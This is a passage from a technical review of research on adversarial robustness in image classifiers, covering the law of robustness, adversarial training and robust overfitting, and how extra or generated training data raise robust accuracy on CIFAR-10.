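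3. A model with p parameters can represent roughly exp(p) meaningfully different functions.
4. One of these functions can be expected to match the noise only if exp(p) × exp(−nd/L²) is not tiny. This requires p to be at least about nd/L², which rearranges to the law.

A model therefore needs about n parameters to fit n labels, but about nd to fit them smoothly, with L close to 1. For CIFAR-10, nd is 50,000 × 3,072, or about 154 million. A WideResNet-28-10 has about 36.5 million parameters, so the law gives L ≥ √(154/36.5), or about 2.

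This is a very weak requirement. Suppose the two classes have scores of +1 and −1, and the label changes at 0. With L = 2, an attacker would have to move an image by at least half its length to change a score from +1 to 0. If pixel values are typically around 0.5, a CIFAR-10 image has a length of about 28, and the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5 is 1/55 of that. For such a small change to bring the score to 0, L would have to be at least 55. Under the law, a network of this size could be about 27 times smoother than that, and therefore robust at the usual budget, so the law can't explain why real networks fail.

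The bound is probably weaker still for real photographs, because they vary in far fewer than 3,072 independent ways. With d = 20, which is close to one estimate for photographs of a single class, the bound would fall to about 0.17.

The law only limits how smooth a network of a given size can be. It doesn't guarantee that a large network will be smooth, because training may find a much rougher function. Hao and Zhang present their result as evidence against the hope that more parameters and benign overfitting would together produce robustness, since their model has many parameters but its Lipschitz constant still grows without limit.

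Bubeck and Sellke left open how their law relates to the robust generalisation gap. More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, connect the two. For a function with Lipschitz constant L, training error E (the mean squared difference from the noisy labels) and an attacker with ℓ2 budget ρ, they prove:

robust generalisation gap ≥ σ² − (√E + Lρ)²

The gap here is in squared error rather than accuracy. The attacker can change any output by at most Lρ, so the average squared error on attacked training inputs is at most (√E + Lρ)². On new inputs, the average squared error is at least σ², because the noise in new labels is unpredictable. With σ = 0.5, a perfect fit (E = 0) and Lρ = 0.1, the gap is at least 0.25 − 0.01 = 0.24.

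This lower bound is largest when ρ = 0, where there is no attack and the gap is the ordinary difference between training and test error. So the inequality shows that fitting noise creates a gap that persists under attack, not that the attack creates the gap. It also does not directly describe the accuracy–robustness gap.

More and colleagues then show that, for arbitrary data distributions, L must be at least of order n^(1/d), the same order as in earlier work. For CIFAR-10, n^(1/d) is about 1.004, so this bound is also too weak to account for the vulnerability of real networks. For functions with low error under attack, they derive a different bound that depends on the attacker's budget. With CIFAR-10's n and d, however, that bound applies only if an unspecified constant is below about one half, and they ran no experiments.

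### Perturbations that stay among realistic images

David Stutz, Matthias Hein and Bernt Schiele tested the connection between adversarial examples and ordinary test errors more directly in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2019). They compared attacks that can change pixels freely with attacks that can only produce realistic images.

For the second kind, they used a generator, a function that turns a short list of numbers (a code) into an image of a chosen class. The attacker changes the code slightly and keeps the class fixed, so a letter A remains a realistic A, though its slant or style may change a little. For one dataset of computer-drawn letters, the researchers built the generator themselves, so they knew exactly which images were possible. For handwritten characters, clothing and faces, they trained neural networks to approximate a generator.

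Both the realistic attacks and the free pixel changes succeeded. As the number of training images grew, ordinary test error and vulnerability to the realistic attacks fell together, while vulnerability to free pixel changes stayed much the same. Training on the realistic adversarial examples also lowered ordinary test error. Stutz and colleagues conclude that realistic adversarial examples are test errors that an attacker has searched for. Free pixel changes lead away from the set of realistic images, so a network can get better at classifying realistic images without becoming more robust to these changes.

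This supports the overfitting hypothesis for realistic adversarial examples, since the limited training data that causes test errors also causes them. It counts against the hypothesis for the usual kind, because reducing ordinary overfitting should have made those rarer too. A network may perform badly away from realistic images without having fitted any noise there, because it had no training images there from which to learn the right answer.

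However, which images count as realistic depends on the generator. A learnt generator may leave out the non-robust features of real photographs, and a perturbation made of those features would then count as unrealistic even though the network had learnt them from real images. The result therefore separates the usual adversarial examples from ordinary test errors, but it doesn't show whether those examples exploit non-robust features or directions in which the training images don't constrain the network.

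## Adversarial training and the overfitting it produces

While standard training lowers the loss only on the original training images, adversarial training lowers it on the worst altered version of each image that an attacker can produce within the budget. Adversarial training makes networks much more robust, but it also produces a large robust generalisation gap, meaning that the networks are much more accurate on attacked training images than on attacked test images.

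### The min–max objective and the training loop

Mądry and colleagues wrote the goal as two nested problems:

minimise over θ: ρ(θ) = E[ max_{δ ∈ S} L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here S is the set of perturbations within the budget, and E is the average over images and their labels. The attacker searches for the perturbation that raises the loss most (the inner problem), and training chooses parameters that keep this worst loss low (the outer problem). If ρ(θ) were close to zero over all images, almost no attack within the budget could succeed. In practice, the average covers only the training images, and PGD only approximates the worst perturbation, so a low training loss doesn't guarantee robustness on new images.

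Each update of the network has five steps:

1. Take a small batch of training images with their labels.
2. Move each image to a random point within its budget.
3. Run PGD on each image while the parameters stay fixed. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven steps with the usual budget of 8/255.
4. Compute the loss on the altered images with their original labels, and its gradient with respect to the parameters.
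5. Move the parameters a short distance against that gradient and discard the altered images.

The next time an image comes up, the network has changed, so the loop attacks it afresh.

The fourth step treats the perturbation as fixed, although the worst perturbation depends on the parameters. Danskin's theorem justifies this. If δ* is the worst perturbation, the gradient of the inner maximum is the gradient of L(θ, x + δ*, y) with δ* held constant. When the parameters change slightly, the worst perturbation may change too, but δ* is already at a maximum, so that change has no first-order effect on the loss. The theorem requires smooth functions and exact maxima, but ReLU networks are not smooth and PGD finds only approximate maxima. Mądry and colleagues nevertheless found that the loss on attacked training images fell steadily.

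Most of the computation in adversarial training goes into the attack. Each PGD step needs one forward and one backward pass through the network, about as much computation as an ordinary update. With seven attack steps per update, adversarial training therefore takes roughly eight times as much computation as standard training for the same number of passes through the data.

Adversarial training also needs larger networks than standard training does. Mądry and colleagues found that small networks trained against PGD gave every image the same label, even though the same networks classified images accurately after standard training. The loss on attacked images fell as they enlarged the networks.

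### A network that fits its training set under attack

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, measured how well this robustness carries over to new images. They adversarially trained a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 until it fitted the training set even under attack. Its robust accuracy was 47% on test images, about 50 points lower than on training images. Its accuracy on unaltered test images was about 87% (the paper calls this figure "error", evidently by mistake).

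The accuracy–robustness gap was therefore about 40 points, while the standard generalisation gap was at most 13, so most of the failure to generalise appeared only under attack. On MNIST, the same method gave a robust test accuracy of around 90% and a fairly small robust generalisation gap, so adversarial training doesn't produce a large gap on every dataset.

Standard networks have almost no robust generalisation gap, so the gap can't explain their vulnerability to adversarial examples. But it limits how much adversarial training can reduce that vulnerability.

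### Robust accuracy peaks and then falls

In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) found that the length of training matters a great deal. They repeated Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment with a wide residual network, ten PGD steps and 200 epochs, or passes through the training set. They divided the learning rate, which controls the size of each update, by ten after epochs 100 and 150.

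Robust test error (the share of test images misclassified under attack) fell to 43.2% shortly after the first drop in the learning rate, then climbed to 51.4% by the end of training. Meanwhile, the network kept improving on attacked training images. Rice and colleagues call this robust overfitting and found it on every dataset they tried. In the table, "best" is the point in training with the lowest robust test error, and "final" is the average over the last five epochs.

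| Dataset and budget | Robust test error, best | Robust test error, final | Clean test error, best | Clean test error, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (photographed house numbers), ℓ∞ 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% | 10.2% | 10.0% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% | 13.9% | 13.4% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 128/255 | 28.4% | 31.1% | 11.3% | 11.0% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% | 47.3% | 45.9% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% | 37.0% | 50.5% |
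| ImageNet, ℓ2 | 63.0% | 94.8% | 40.1% | 63.2% |

On CIFAR-10, error on clean images fell slightly as adversarial training continued, while robust error (error on adversarially altered images) rose. Anyone who monitored only clean accuracy would have missed the problem. The gap between clean and robust accuracy grew from 29.3 to 38.0 points. Stopping when robust error was lowest would have prevented that growth, but the 29.3-point gap would have remained.

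The ImageNet figures are less clear. Rice and colleagues continued training networks that other researchers had released, and the results fluctuated widely from epoch to epoch. Clean error rose sharply too, so some of the collapse may come from unstable training. The paper also gives the ℓ2 budget as 76/255, 128/255 and 3 in different places.

Standard training usually shows no such decline. Researchers often train a network until it fits all its training images because its test performance tends to keep improving even after that point.

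Rice and colleagues tried several smoother learning-rate schedules, but robust overfitting still occurred, and the best robust error was worse than with sudden drops in the learning rate. On SVHN, where they started with a lower learning rate, robust error began to rise before any drop. This suggests that robust overfitting begins once updates are small enough, whatever the schedule. Network size doesn't explain the overfitting either, because robust error at the end of training was much higher than its lowest value at every network width, although the widest networks had the lowest error at both points.

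### Early stopping matches newer methods

Robust overfitting had distorted comparisons between training methods. TRADES, a 2019 method that balances clean accuracy against robustness, looked clearly better than ordinary adversarial training, with a published robust error of 43.4% on CIFAR-10. Rice and colleagues found that this result depended on stopping training soon after the first drop in the learning rate. When they trained TRADES to the end, its robust error rose to 50.6%. Ordinary adversarial training with the same architecture and attack reached 42.3% at its best point.

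Choosing that point by looking at the test images gives an unfair advantage, so they also set aside 1,000 training images and used these to decide when to stop. For a smaller network, a ResNet-18, this gave a robust test error of 46.9%, compared with 46.7% at the best point. They then tested the usual remedies for overfitting on the same architecture, with the best setting they found for each:

| Remedy | Robust test error, best | Robust test error, final |
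|---|---|---|
| Early stopping with held-out images | 46.7% | 46.9% |
| Penalty on the absolute size of the weights | 48.6% | 53.0% |
| Penalty on the squared size of the weights (weight decay) | 46.4% | 55.2% |
| Cutout, which blanks out a random patch of each image | 46.7% | 48.8% |
| Mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels | 46.3% | 49.1% |

None of the other remedies matched early stopping when training ran to the end, and combining them with early stopping improved the result by at most 0.4 points. Strong penalties could prevent robust overfitting, but only by keeping the network from learning enough. Rice and colleagues clearly improved the early-stopping result, to 40.2%, when they added 500,000 extra images with machine-assigned labels.

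### Training images that resist robust learning

Lee and Chung (2026), in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, trace robust overfitting to particular training images. They trained 60 ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, using six robust training methods with ten random starts per method, and examined each network at its peak robust accuracy. All 60 networks classified 21,899 of the 50,000 training images correctly and misclassified another 5,217.

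To test whether these hard images cause robust overfitting, Lee and Chung replaced up to 20% of the easy images in their training sets with hard ones. As the share of hard images grew, ordinary adversarial training produced a larger gap between robust training and test accuracy. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed the supposed cause directly.

Their theory explains how a few images can do so much damage. In a simplified problem with two classes, every image has one patch with a class signal and other patches with random noise. The network can learn the signal in the easy images, but its design prevents it from using the signal in the hard ones. Let z be the network's score in favour of the correct class, with z = 0 meaning complete uncertainty, and let p be the probability that the training label gives to that class. The training loss implies that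 an image pushes the score upwards with a strength of:

push = p − 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

With an ordinary label (p = 1), an easy image's push falls to about 0.007 by the time it reaches z = 5. A hard image at z = 0 still has a push of 0.5, about 75 times as much. The network can't use the hard image's signal, so it can lower the remaining loss only by memorising the image's noise. An attacker can then add a little of this memorised noise to a new image and overpower the signal that the network did learn.

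Lee and Chung prove that robust test error tends to zero if all the training images are easy, but stays at about one half or more if even a few are hard. The proof assumes that the attacker can alter only the signal patch during training but the whole image at test time.

Larger networks have fewer hard images. MobileNet-V2, a small network, had 8,979, while the large WideResNet-34-10 had 1,559. Lee and Chung infer that the images need robust features that small networks can't represent, rather than being corrupt. However, a larger network could also have fewer hard images because it has memorised more wrong labels by the time its robustness peaks. Rice and colleagues found robust overfitting at every width, so the number of hard images can't be the only thing that determines its severity.

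### Less certain labels

The formula also suggests a remedy, which is to use less confident labels for hard images. If a hard image's label gives the correct class a probability of only 0.5, the push at z = 0 is zero and training does not drive the network to memorise noise. Adversarial distillation can supply such labels by training a student network to match the probabilities that a robust teacher network assigns.

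Lee and Chung compared a teacher that was very confident about the hard images with one that was uncertain. They differed in the average entropy of their answers, which was 0.059 for the first and 1.882 for the second. Entropy measures uncertainty and can't exceed 2.3 with ten classes. The table averages the students' results over five distillation methods.

| Student's result on CIFAR-10 | Confident teacher | Uncertain teacher |
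|---|---|---|
| Final clean accuracy | 84.33% | 85.10% |
| Final robust accuracy (AutoAttack) | 40.68% | 50.59% |
| Fall in robust accuracy from peak to end | 7.23 points | 0.53 points |
| Robust generalisation gap | 53.20 points | 28.13 points |

The uncertain teacher almost eliminated the drop in robust accuracy late in training. Its students still had a robust generalisation gap of 28 points and an accuracy–robustness gap of about 35 points, so preventing robust overfitting doesn't close either gap.

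The confident teacher was a highly robust network. Among the public networks that Lee and Chung tested as teachers, more robust ones tended to produce less robust students, while those less certain about the hard images tended to get better results. But a teacher that is uncertain about hard images may also be less certain about the rest, so these comparisons don't prove that uncertainty about the hard images alone explains the better results.

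A network can also learn from an earlier version of itself. In Lee and Chung's experiments, a teacher saved at peak robustness reduced overfitting in the student, while a teacher saved at the end of training made the overfitting worse.

### Features that several classes share

Wei, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, propose that networks lose robustness when they stop using features common to several classes. Wheels, for example, don't distinguish a car from a truck, but they help rule out a cat or a frog. Early in training, the network learns both shared features and features specific to one class. Later, the shared features keep the training loss from falling further, because wheels also raise the score for "truck" when the correct label is "car".

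To measure this, Wei and colleagues recorded how much each feature in a network's last hidden layer contributed to the score of an attacked image's true class. They averaged these contributions over the test images of each class and compared every pair of classes by cosine similarity, where 1 is a perfect match. For CIFAR-10, the positive similarities add up to at most 90.

Wei and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 for 200 epochs at a budget of 8/255. Between the most robust point, at epoch 108, and the end of training, the total fell from 25.6 to 9.0, or from about 0.28 to 0.10 per pair. Robust accuracy fell from 47.8% to 42.5%. Similarity also fell on CIFAR-100, under ℓ2 attacks and in a small vision transformer. It hardly changed in three cases where robust overfitting was mild or absent:

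- adversarial training with a budget of only 2/255
- adversarial training with distillation
- the later epochs of standard training

Wei and colleagues also analyse a linear classifier with three classes, where each class has one feature of its own and shares another with each of the other two. They prove that once the perturbations allowed in training exceed a threshold size, adversarial training gives the shared features no weight, even though some weight on them would make the classifier more likely to be correct under attack. Smoothed labels, which assign a little probability to the incorrect classes, raise that threshold.

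The experiments on real networks show only that similarity and robustness fall together. Training that keeps pushing class scores apart could reduce similarity as a side effect, while memorised noise causes the loss of robustness. Wei and colleagues expect networks to memorise training images at this stage, so the two explanations are compatible. Distillation can't distinguish between them, because softer labels should both preserve shared features and reduce the pressure to memorise. A better test would preserve the shared features while still training on hard images with ordinary labels.

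### Perturbed labels and sharp minima

Another explanation is that adversarial training creates its own label noise. A perturbation may make a cat picture slightly more dog-like, but the picture is still labelled "cat" with complete certainty, so a network that fits such labels exactly would be fitting errors. *Robust overfitting may be mitigated by properly learned smoothening* (2021) replaces these labels with softer ones learnt during training. Wei and colleagues cite an increase in robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 41% to 48% for this approach.

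That gain fits the label-noise explanation, but it fits the explanations based on hard images and shared features just as well. Results at different budgets are more informative. If perturbations create the noise, larger ones should create more of it and make robust overfitting worse. Robust overfitting does get worse as the budget rises from 2/255 to 8/255, but it becomes milder beyond that. Robust accuracy falls from its peak by 5.3 points at 8/255, 4.6 at 12/255 and 3.2 at 16/255. Wei and colleagues suggest that networks trained with very large budgets learn fewer shared features and so have fewer to lose. The label-noise explanation could still hold if these networks were less able to fit their training labels.

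A further hypothesis concerns the shape of the loss as a function of the parameters. A network may settle in a sharp minimum, where the training loss is low but rises steeply if the parameters change slightly. The loss on new images differs a little from the training loss, so it may be much higher at the same point. Two remedies aim for flatter minima:

- Weight averaging keeps a running average of the parameters during training and uses the averaged network for classification.
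- Adversarial weight perturbation briefly shifts the parameters in a direction that raises the loss, computes the update there, and then undoes the shift. It combines the usual attack on the images with the idea behind sharpness-aware minimisation.

Both remedies also make it harder for a network to memorise individual training images, so they should help if memorisation causes robust overfitting. An improvement from either one would therefore not prove that sharpness is the cause. The experiment with replaced images remains the most direct evidence for any of these explanations.

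### When fitting every image does no harm

Under some conditions, an adversarially trained classifier can fit its training set and still be robust on new images. Chen and colleagues proved this for linear classifiers in 2021. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) extends the result to a simplified vision transformer with one attention layer, which learns how much weight to give each patch of an image.

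In their model, one patch of each image contains a signal vector μ that depends on the class. The other patches contain random noise with variance σ² in each of d dimensions. The signal-to-noise ratio is:

SNR = ‖μ‖ / (σ√d)

For small attack budgets, the main condition is that N · SNR² exceeds some constant, where N is the number of training images and SNR is the signal-to-noise ratio. Roughly, images of the same class all push the network towards the same signal, while each image's noise pushes it in a different direction. With enough images or a strong enough signal, the signal outweighs the noise even though the network fits every training image.

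Zhang and colleagues prove that the training loss under attack then becomes as small as desired, and that robust test error is at most

exp( −C · d · SNR² · (1 − τ/‖μ‖)² )

Here C is a constant and τ is the ℓ2 budget for each patch. With τ = 0, this is also their bound on clean test error. When τ is half the signal's length, the exponent is a quarter as large, so the guarantee is much weaker under attack.

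When the attack budget τ is moderate, the attention layer barely learns and the transformer behaves like a linear model, which needs a higher signal-to-noise ratio and more training. Once τ reaches the length of the signal, the attacker can make the signals of the two classes identical, so every classifier has a robust error of at least 25%.

This is consistent with the theory of Lee and Chung, who also predict robust generalisation when, as Zhang and colleagues assume, every training image has a correct label and a signal that the network can learn. It is also consistent with the theory of Hao and Zhang, in which harmful overfitting comes from noise in the labels. Together, the three theories suggest that the harm comes from images or labels that a network can fit only by memorising them, not from a perfect fit itself.

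Zhang and colleagues' experiments support their condition in small, controlled settings. On artificial data with 2 to 22 training examples, accuracy rose sharply along the predicted boundary, where N · SNR² is constant. The same pattern appeared on MNIST with random noise added to the images, and they report consistent results on CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet. These tests show how accuracy depends on sample size and noise, but not whether the original photographs meet the theory's conditions. The robust overfitting on CIFAR-10 suggests that the photographs don't meet those conditions at the usual budget.

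### Catastrophic overfitting in one-step training

Adversarial training with PGD takes about eight times as much computation as standard training. Replacing PGD with a single gradient-sign step reduces this to about twice as much, but it introduces a different failure, catastrophic overfitting, in which accuracy under PGD suddenly falls to nearly zero. Mądry and colleagues had already noticed that with large perturbation budgets, networks trained on one-step attacks fitted those attacks and had no robustness to PGD.

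*Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (Lin, 2025) links the collapse to abnormal adversarial examples, which are altered training images that fail to mislead the network even though the attack should have raised its loss. Training on them distorts the decision boundary around the images, which produces more such examples. In one run with a perturbation budget of 16/255, the network collapsed at the ninth epoch. Lin found that suppressing abnormal examples can prevent the collapse. Lin also attributes the collapse to shortcuts that let the network resist the one-step attack without learning real robustness, and disrupts these shortcuts by perturbing the weights during training.

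Catastrophic overfitting and robust overfitting affect different gaps. In catastrophic overfitting, the network overfits to a weak attack, and PGD fools it even on its training images. The robust generalisation gap is therefore small, but the accuracy–robustness gap is very large. In robust overfitting, the network stays robust on the training images but loses some robustness on new ones, even against the attack used in training. Rice and colleagues point out that running PGD on a few training images therefore reveals catastrophic overfitting but not robust overfitting.

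One-step training can also produce robust overfitting without catastrophic collapse. When Rice and colleagues reduced the step size from 10/255 to 7/255 on CIFAR-10, they prevented the collapse, but robust test error still rose from a low of 53.7% to 59.8% by the end of training. A shorter run of 50 epochs, with a learning rate that rose and then fell, avoided both problems and ended with a robust test error of 53.2%.

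## Why robust accuracy needs more data, and how far data has raised it

Preventing robust overfitting still leaves a large robust generalisation gap. Schmidt and colleagues had measured a gap of about 50 points on CIFAR-10 and suspected that the training set was too small. They proved that for some problems, a training set large enough for high clean accuracy is too small for robust accuracy, whatever the learning method.

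### One example is enough until someone attacks

Their first model has two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1. Each example is a list of d numbers:

x = yθ + σg

Here θ is a fixed list of numbers that the learner doesn't know, with entries of typical size 1. The list g is random noise whose entries each follow a normal distribution with variance 1. One class therefore centres on θ and the other on −θ.

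A learner who has seen a single example can multiply it by its label and use the result, w = yx, as the weights of a linear classifier. On a new example, θ contributes about d to the score and the noise contributes about σ²√d. Schmidt and colleagues prove that the classifier's clean error is at most 1% if σ² is small enough compared with √d. This is possible even when the noise in each entry is several times as large as the signal, because the classifier combines weak evidence from thousands of entries.

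An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of ε can shift the score by ε(|w₁| + … + |w_d|). When the weights come from a single example, they consist mostly of noise, which increases this sum without helping the classifier. Averaging yx over n examples divides the noise in each weight by √n, so the attacker can do less damage while the signal stays the same. Schmidt and colleagues prove that the robust error is at most 1% with:

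- one example, if ε is at most ¼d^(−1/4)
- on the order of ε²√d examples, if ε is larger than that but at most ¼

For d = 3,072, the size of a CIFAR-10 image, the first limit is about 0.034. Budgets up to that limit require no extra data.

For example, let every entry of θ be +1 or −1, and let σ = 4.5. A classifier learnt from one example has a clean error of about 0.5%. Its robust error is about 1% at ε = 0.034 but 42% at ε = 0.25. Averaging four examples reduces the robust error at ε = 0.25 to about 0.6%.

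### Why no learning method can avoid the cost

Schmidt and colleagues also prove a lower bound. With σ² on the order of √d, every learning method has a robust error close to one half if the number of examples is below about

ε²√d / log d

The proof assumes that each entry of θ is random and follows a bell curve. After n examples, the learner's best estimate of θ is a list z with entries of typical size √(n/(σ² + n)), which is small when n is much smaller than σ². As far as the learner can tell, new examples of class +1 scatter around z, and those of class −1 scatter the same way around −z.

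If no entry of z is larger than ε, the attacker can subtract z from every example of class +1 and add it to every example of class −1. Both classes then scatter around zero, and the learner has no information that can separate them. The logarithm appears because even the largest of the d entries must be no larger than ε. The same perturbation works against every learning method, so adversarial examples in this model transfer between classifiers.

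The bound describes how the number of training examples needed for robust accuracy grows with dimension, but it doesn't give a useful figure for small images. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, restate it with an explicit constant. When one example is enough for clean accuracy, robust accuracy needs at least ε²√d/(8 log d) examples. At ε = 0.25 and d = 3,072, that is about 0.05 examples, a minimum that any training set meets. The minimum exceeds one example only when d approaches four million.

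### Black-and-white pixels

In the second model, every entry of an example is either +1 or −1. The two classes have exactly opposite templates, and each entry matches its class's template with probability slightly above one half. One example is again enough for a clean error of 1%. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to be robust, and if the allowed perturbation exceeds a certain small size, they can't be robust at all.

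A simple non-linear step removes the need for extra data. If the classifier first rounds every entry to +1 or −1, it undoes any change smaller than 1, and a single training example is then enough for a robust error of at most 1% against such changes. Two problems that need equally little data for clean accuracy can therefore need very different amounts for robust accuracy.

MNIST digits resemble the second model because most of their pixels are nearly black or nearly white. Schmidt and colleagues replaced the first layer of an MNIST network with fixed thresholds and found that the network needed far fewer training images to become robust. At a budget of 0.1, the thresholds alone gave nearly the best robustness known at the time. The same change made no significant difference on CIFAR-10, whose pixels take many intermediate values. MNIST's nearly binary pixels probably explain why adversarial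 training leaves only a small robust generalisation gap on that dataset, and they make it a poor test of defences for photographs.

### What the models leave out

Schmidt and colleagues also trained networks on subsets of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN. Reaching a given robust accuracy took far more images than reaching the same clean accuracy. On SVHN, which has over 600,000 training images, clean accuracy levelled off well before robust accuracy did. Robust accuracy therefore needs more data on real images too, though the formulas may not apply to them.

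One reason is that the lower bound applies to methods that must work for almost any θ. Schmidt and colleagues acknowledge that real images may contain less noise than the model assumes, and that a network's design may already include useful knowledge about images. The budgets are also on different scales, so the free budget of 0.034 can't be compared directly with 8/255 (about 0.031). The model measures ε relative to the class signal in each entry, while 8/255 is a fraction of the range of pixel values.

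More importantly, in the Gaussian model, extra ordinary examples are enough to make the classifier robust without adversarial training. Real networks don't behave this way. When Carmon and colleagues added 500,000 images to a network's training data and used standard training, its clean accuracy was 96.4% and its robust accuracy was 0%. A shortage of data may explain much of the robust generalisation gap after adversarial training, but it doesn't explain the gap between accuracy and robustness in standard networks.

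### Robust generalisation may need larger networks

Network size may also limit robust accuracy. In *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2022) prove that, for two well-separated classes, a moderately large ReLU network can be robust on its training set, but a fixed robust generalisation gap remains unless the network's size grows exponentially with the dimension d. Bubeck and Sellke's law of robustness, by contrast, limits how smoothly a network can fit noisy labels.

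For d = 3,072, exponential growth means a network whose parameter count has over a thousand digits, which no one could build. But the same paper proves that about exp(ck) parameters, where c is an unspecified constant, are enough for data that vary in only k ways. One estimate of k for photographs of a single class is close to 20. If k = 20 and c = 1, the network needs about 500 million parameters, and the largest robust networks for CIFAR-10 have several hundred million. A different c could change this figure enormously, so the theorem shows that size can be an obstacle, but not that it limits current networks.

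*Generalizability of Neural Networks Minimizing Empirical Risk Based on Expressive Ability* (2025) applies a similar idea to standard training. If robust features are harder to fit than fragile ones, a network trained only on unaltered images will learn the fragile ones first.

### Extra images without labels

Images are cheap to collect but expensive to label. Carmon and colleagues prove that in the Gaussian model the extra examples need no labels. A first classifier, trained on the few labelled examples, assigns labels to the rest. Many of these labels are wrong, but more are right, so averaging the examples with their assigned labels preserves the signal and cancels out the noise. The number of examples needed grows by only a constant factor.

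They turned this into a method for neural networks, called robust self-training:

1. Train a standard network on the labelled images.
2. Use it to label the unlabelled images.
3. Train a second network on both sets with a robust method, in this case TRADES.

The second step can use a standard network because it only requires accuracy on unaltered images, which standard networks have. For CIFAR-10, the extra images came from 80 Million Tiny Images, the collection from which CIFAR-10 was selected. Carmon and colleagues trained a classifier to pick out 50,000 relevant images per class and excluded any that were close to a test image.

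At 8/255, robust accuracy rose from 55.4% for the earlier TRADES network to 62.5%, and clean accuracy rose from 84.9% to 89.7%. Because both rose, the gap between them shrank only from 29.5 to 27.2 points. The robust accuracies were measured with PGD attacks and would probably be lower under AutoAttack. Using 100,000 extra images gave about half the benefit of using 500,000.

SVHN's 531,000 extra images have true labels, so they can be used to measure how much robust accuracy is lost by training on guessed labels instead. At 4/255, adversarial training on the 73,000 core images gave a robust accuracy of 75.3%. Adding the extra images with guessed labels raised it to 86.0%, and adding them with their true labels raised it to 86.4%, so nearly all the benefit came from the images themselves.

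### Images from generative models

The owners of the Tiny Images collection withdrew it over offensive content. In *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021) replaced it with pictures from a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from pictures and can then turn pure noise into new ones. The model was trained only on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, so the method needs no outside images. A standard classifier with 95.68% accuracy labelled the new pictures, and every training batch mixed them with originals in a fixed proportion.

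A generative model trained on the original images can still add to them, because its pictures fill in some of the space between training images, where adversarial training would otherwise have no examples. Gowal and colleagues used the features of another network to find each generated picture's nearest neighbours. About 29% of the diffusion model's pictures were closest to a training image, 29% to a test image and the rest to another generated picture. With mixup, which blends existing images, 90% were closest to a training image.

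Even crude generated images helped a little. Gowal and colleagues fitted a bell curve to the pixels of each class and sampled blurry images from it. Training on these images raised the robust accuracy of a WideResNet-28-10 from 54.4% to 55.4%. Using one million images from the diffusion model instead raised it to 60.7%.

In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) used a newer diffusion model that generates images of a requested class, so the requested class serves as the label. For their largest sets, each batch contained 20% original and 80% generated images. They report that the generated images eliminated robust overfitting.

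Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, went further and trained a network of 366 million parameters on 300 million different generated images. The table compares large networks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The last column gives the largest possible robust generalisation gap, which is 100% minus robust test accuracy.

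| Generated images and network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Accuracy–robustness gap | Robust generalisation gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, WideResNet-70-16 | 85.29% | 57.14% | 28.2 points | at most 42.9 points |
| 100 million, WideResNet-70-16 (Gowal and colleagues) | 88.74% | 66.10% | 22.6 points | at most 33.9 points |
| 50 million, WideResNet-70-16 (Wang and colleagues) | 93.25% | 70.69% | 22.6 points | at most 29.3 points |
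| 300 million, WideResNet-94-16 (Bartoldson and colleagues) | 93.68% | 73.71% | 20.0 points | at most 26.3 points |

The better diffusion model raised both robust and clean accuracy by 4.6 points, so the gap between them did not change. On CIFAR-100, the gap widened from 30.8 to 32.6 points. Wang and colleagues' network, trained with generated images, had a robust accuracy of 42.67% and a clean accuracy of 75.22%, compared with 30.03% and 60.86% for an earlier network of the same design trained without generated images.

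How much a generated image adds also depends on the generator's training data. On TinyImageNet, a 200-class subset of ImageNet, Gowal and colleagues reached a robust accuracy of 21.56% without generated images. Wang and colleagues reached 23.40% with a generator trained only on TinyImageNet, and 31.30% with one trained on all of ImageNet. Most of the gain came from the additional real photographs used to train the second generator.

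In the 2024 study, Bartoldson and colleagues trained one network on 300 million generated images and no original ones. It saw each image essentially once, so it had little opportunity to memorise individual images. Its clean accuracy was 93.27% and its robust accuracy 71.7%. A gap of over 21 points therefore remains even when a network can hardly overfit to particular training images. The network may still inherit errors from the generator, which was itself trained on a limited set of images.

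### A formula for robustness and its ceiling

Bartoldson and colleagues trained WideResNets with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million generated images, and fitted a formula to their loss on the CIFAR-10 test set. With N parameters, D training images and an image-quality score F, it reads:

loss ≈ 6.69/N^0.24 + 9.89(1 + F)^(−0.28)/D^0.23 + 0.48(1 + F)^0.16

F is the Fréchet inception distance, which measures how far the statistics of generated images differ from those of real ones and is zero for a perfect generator. The loss combines performance on unaltered and attacked images. A second fit converts it into robust accuracy under PGD:

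robust accuracy ≈ 1.2575 − 0.7496 × loss

For the largest network, D is 500 million (some images appeared twice) and F is 1.65, the value for their best generator. The three terms are then about 0.06, 0.08 and 0.56, and the predicted robust accuracy is 73.7%, close to the measured value. The last term makes up four fifths of the loss, and neither a larger network nor more images of the same quality can reduce it. Using ten times as many parameters and ten times as many images would take about 100 times as much computation and add about four percentage points to robust accuracy.

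With unlimited parameters, the formula gives a ceiling of about 84% for images of this quality and about 90% for perfect images. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that human performance is also near 90%, and that reaching it even with perfect images would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of 2024. They conclude that progress has to come from better training methods and network designs.

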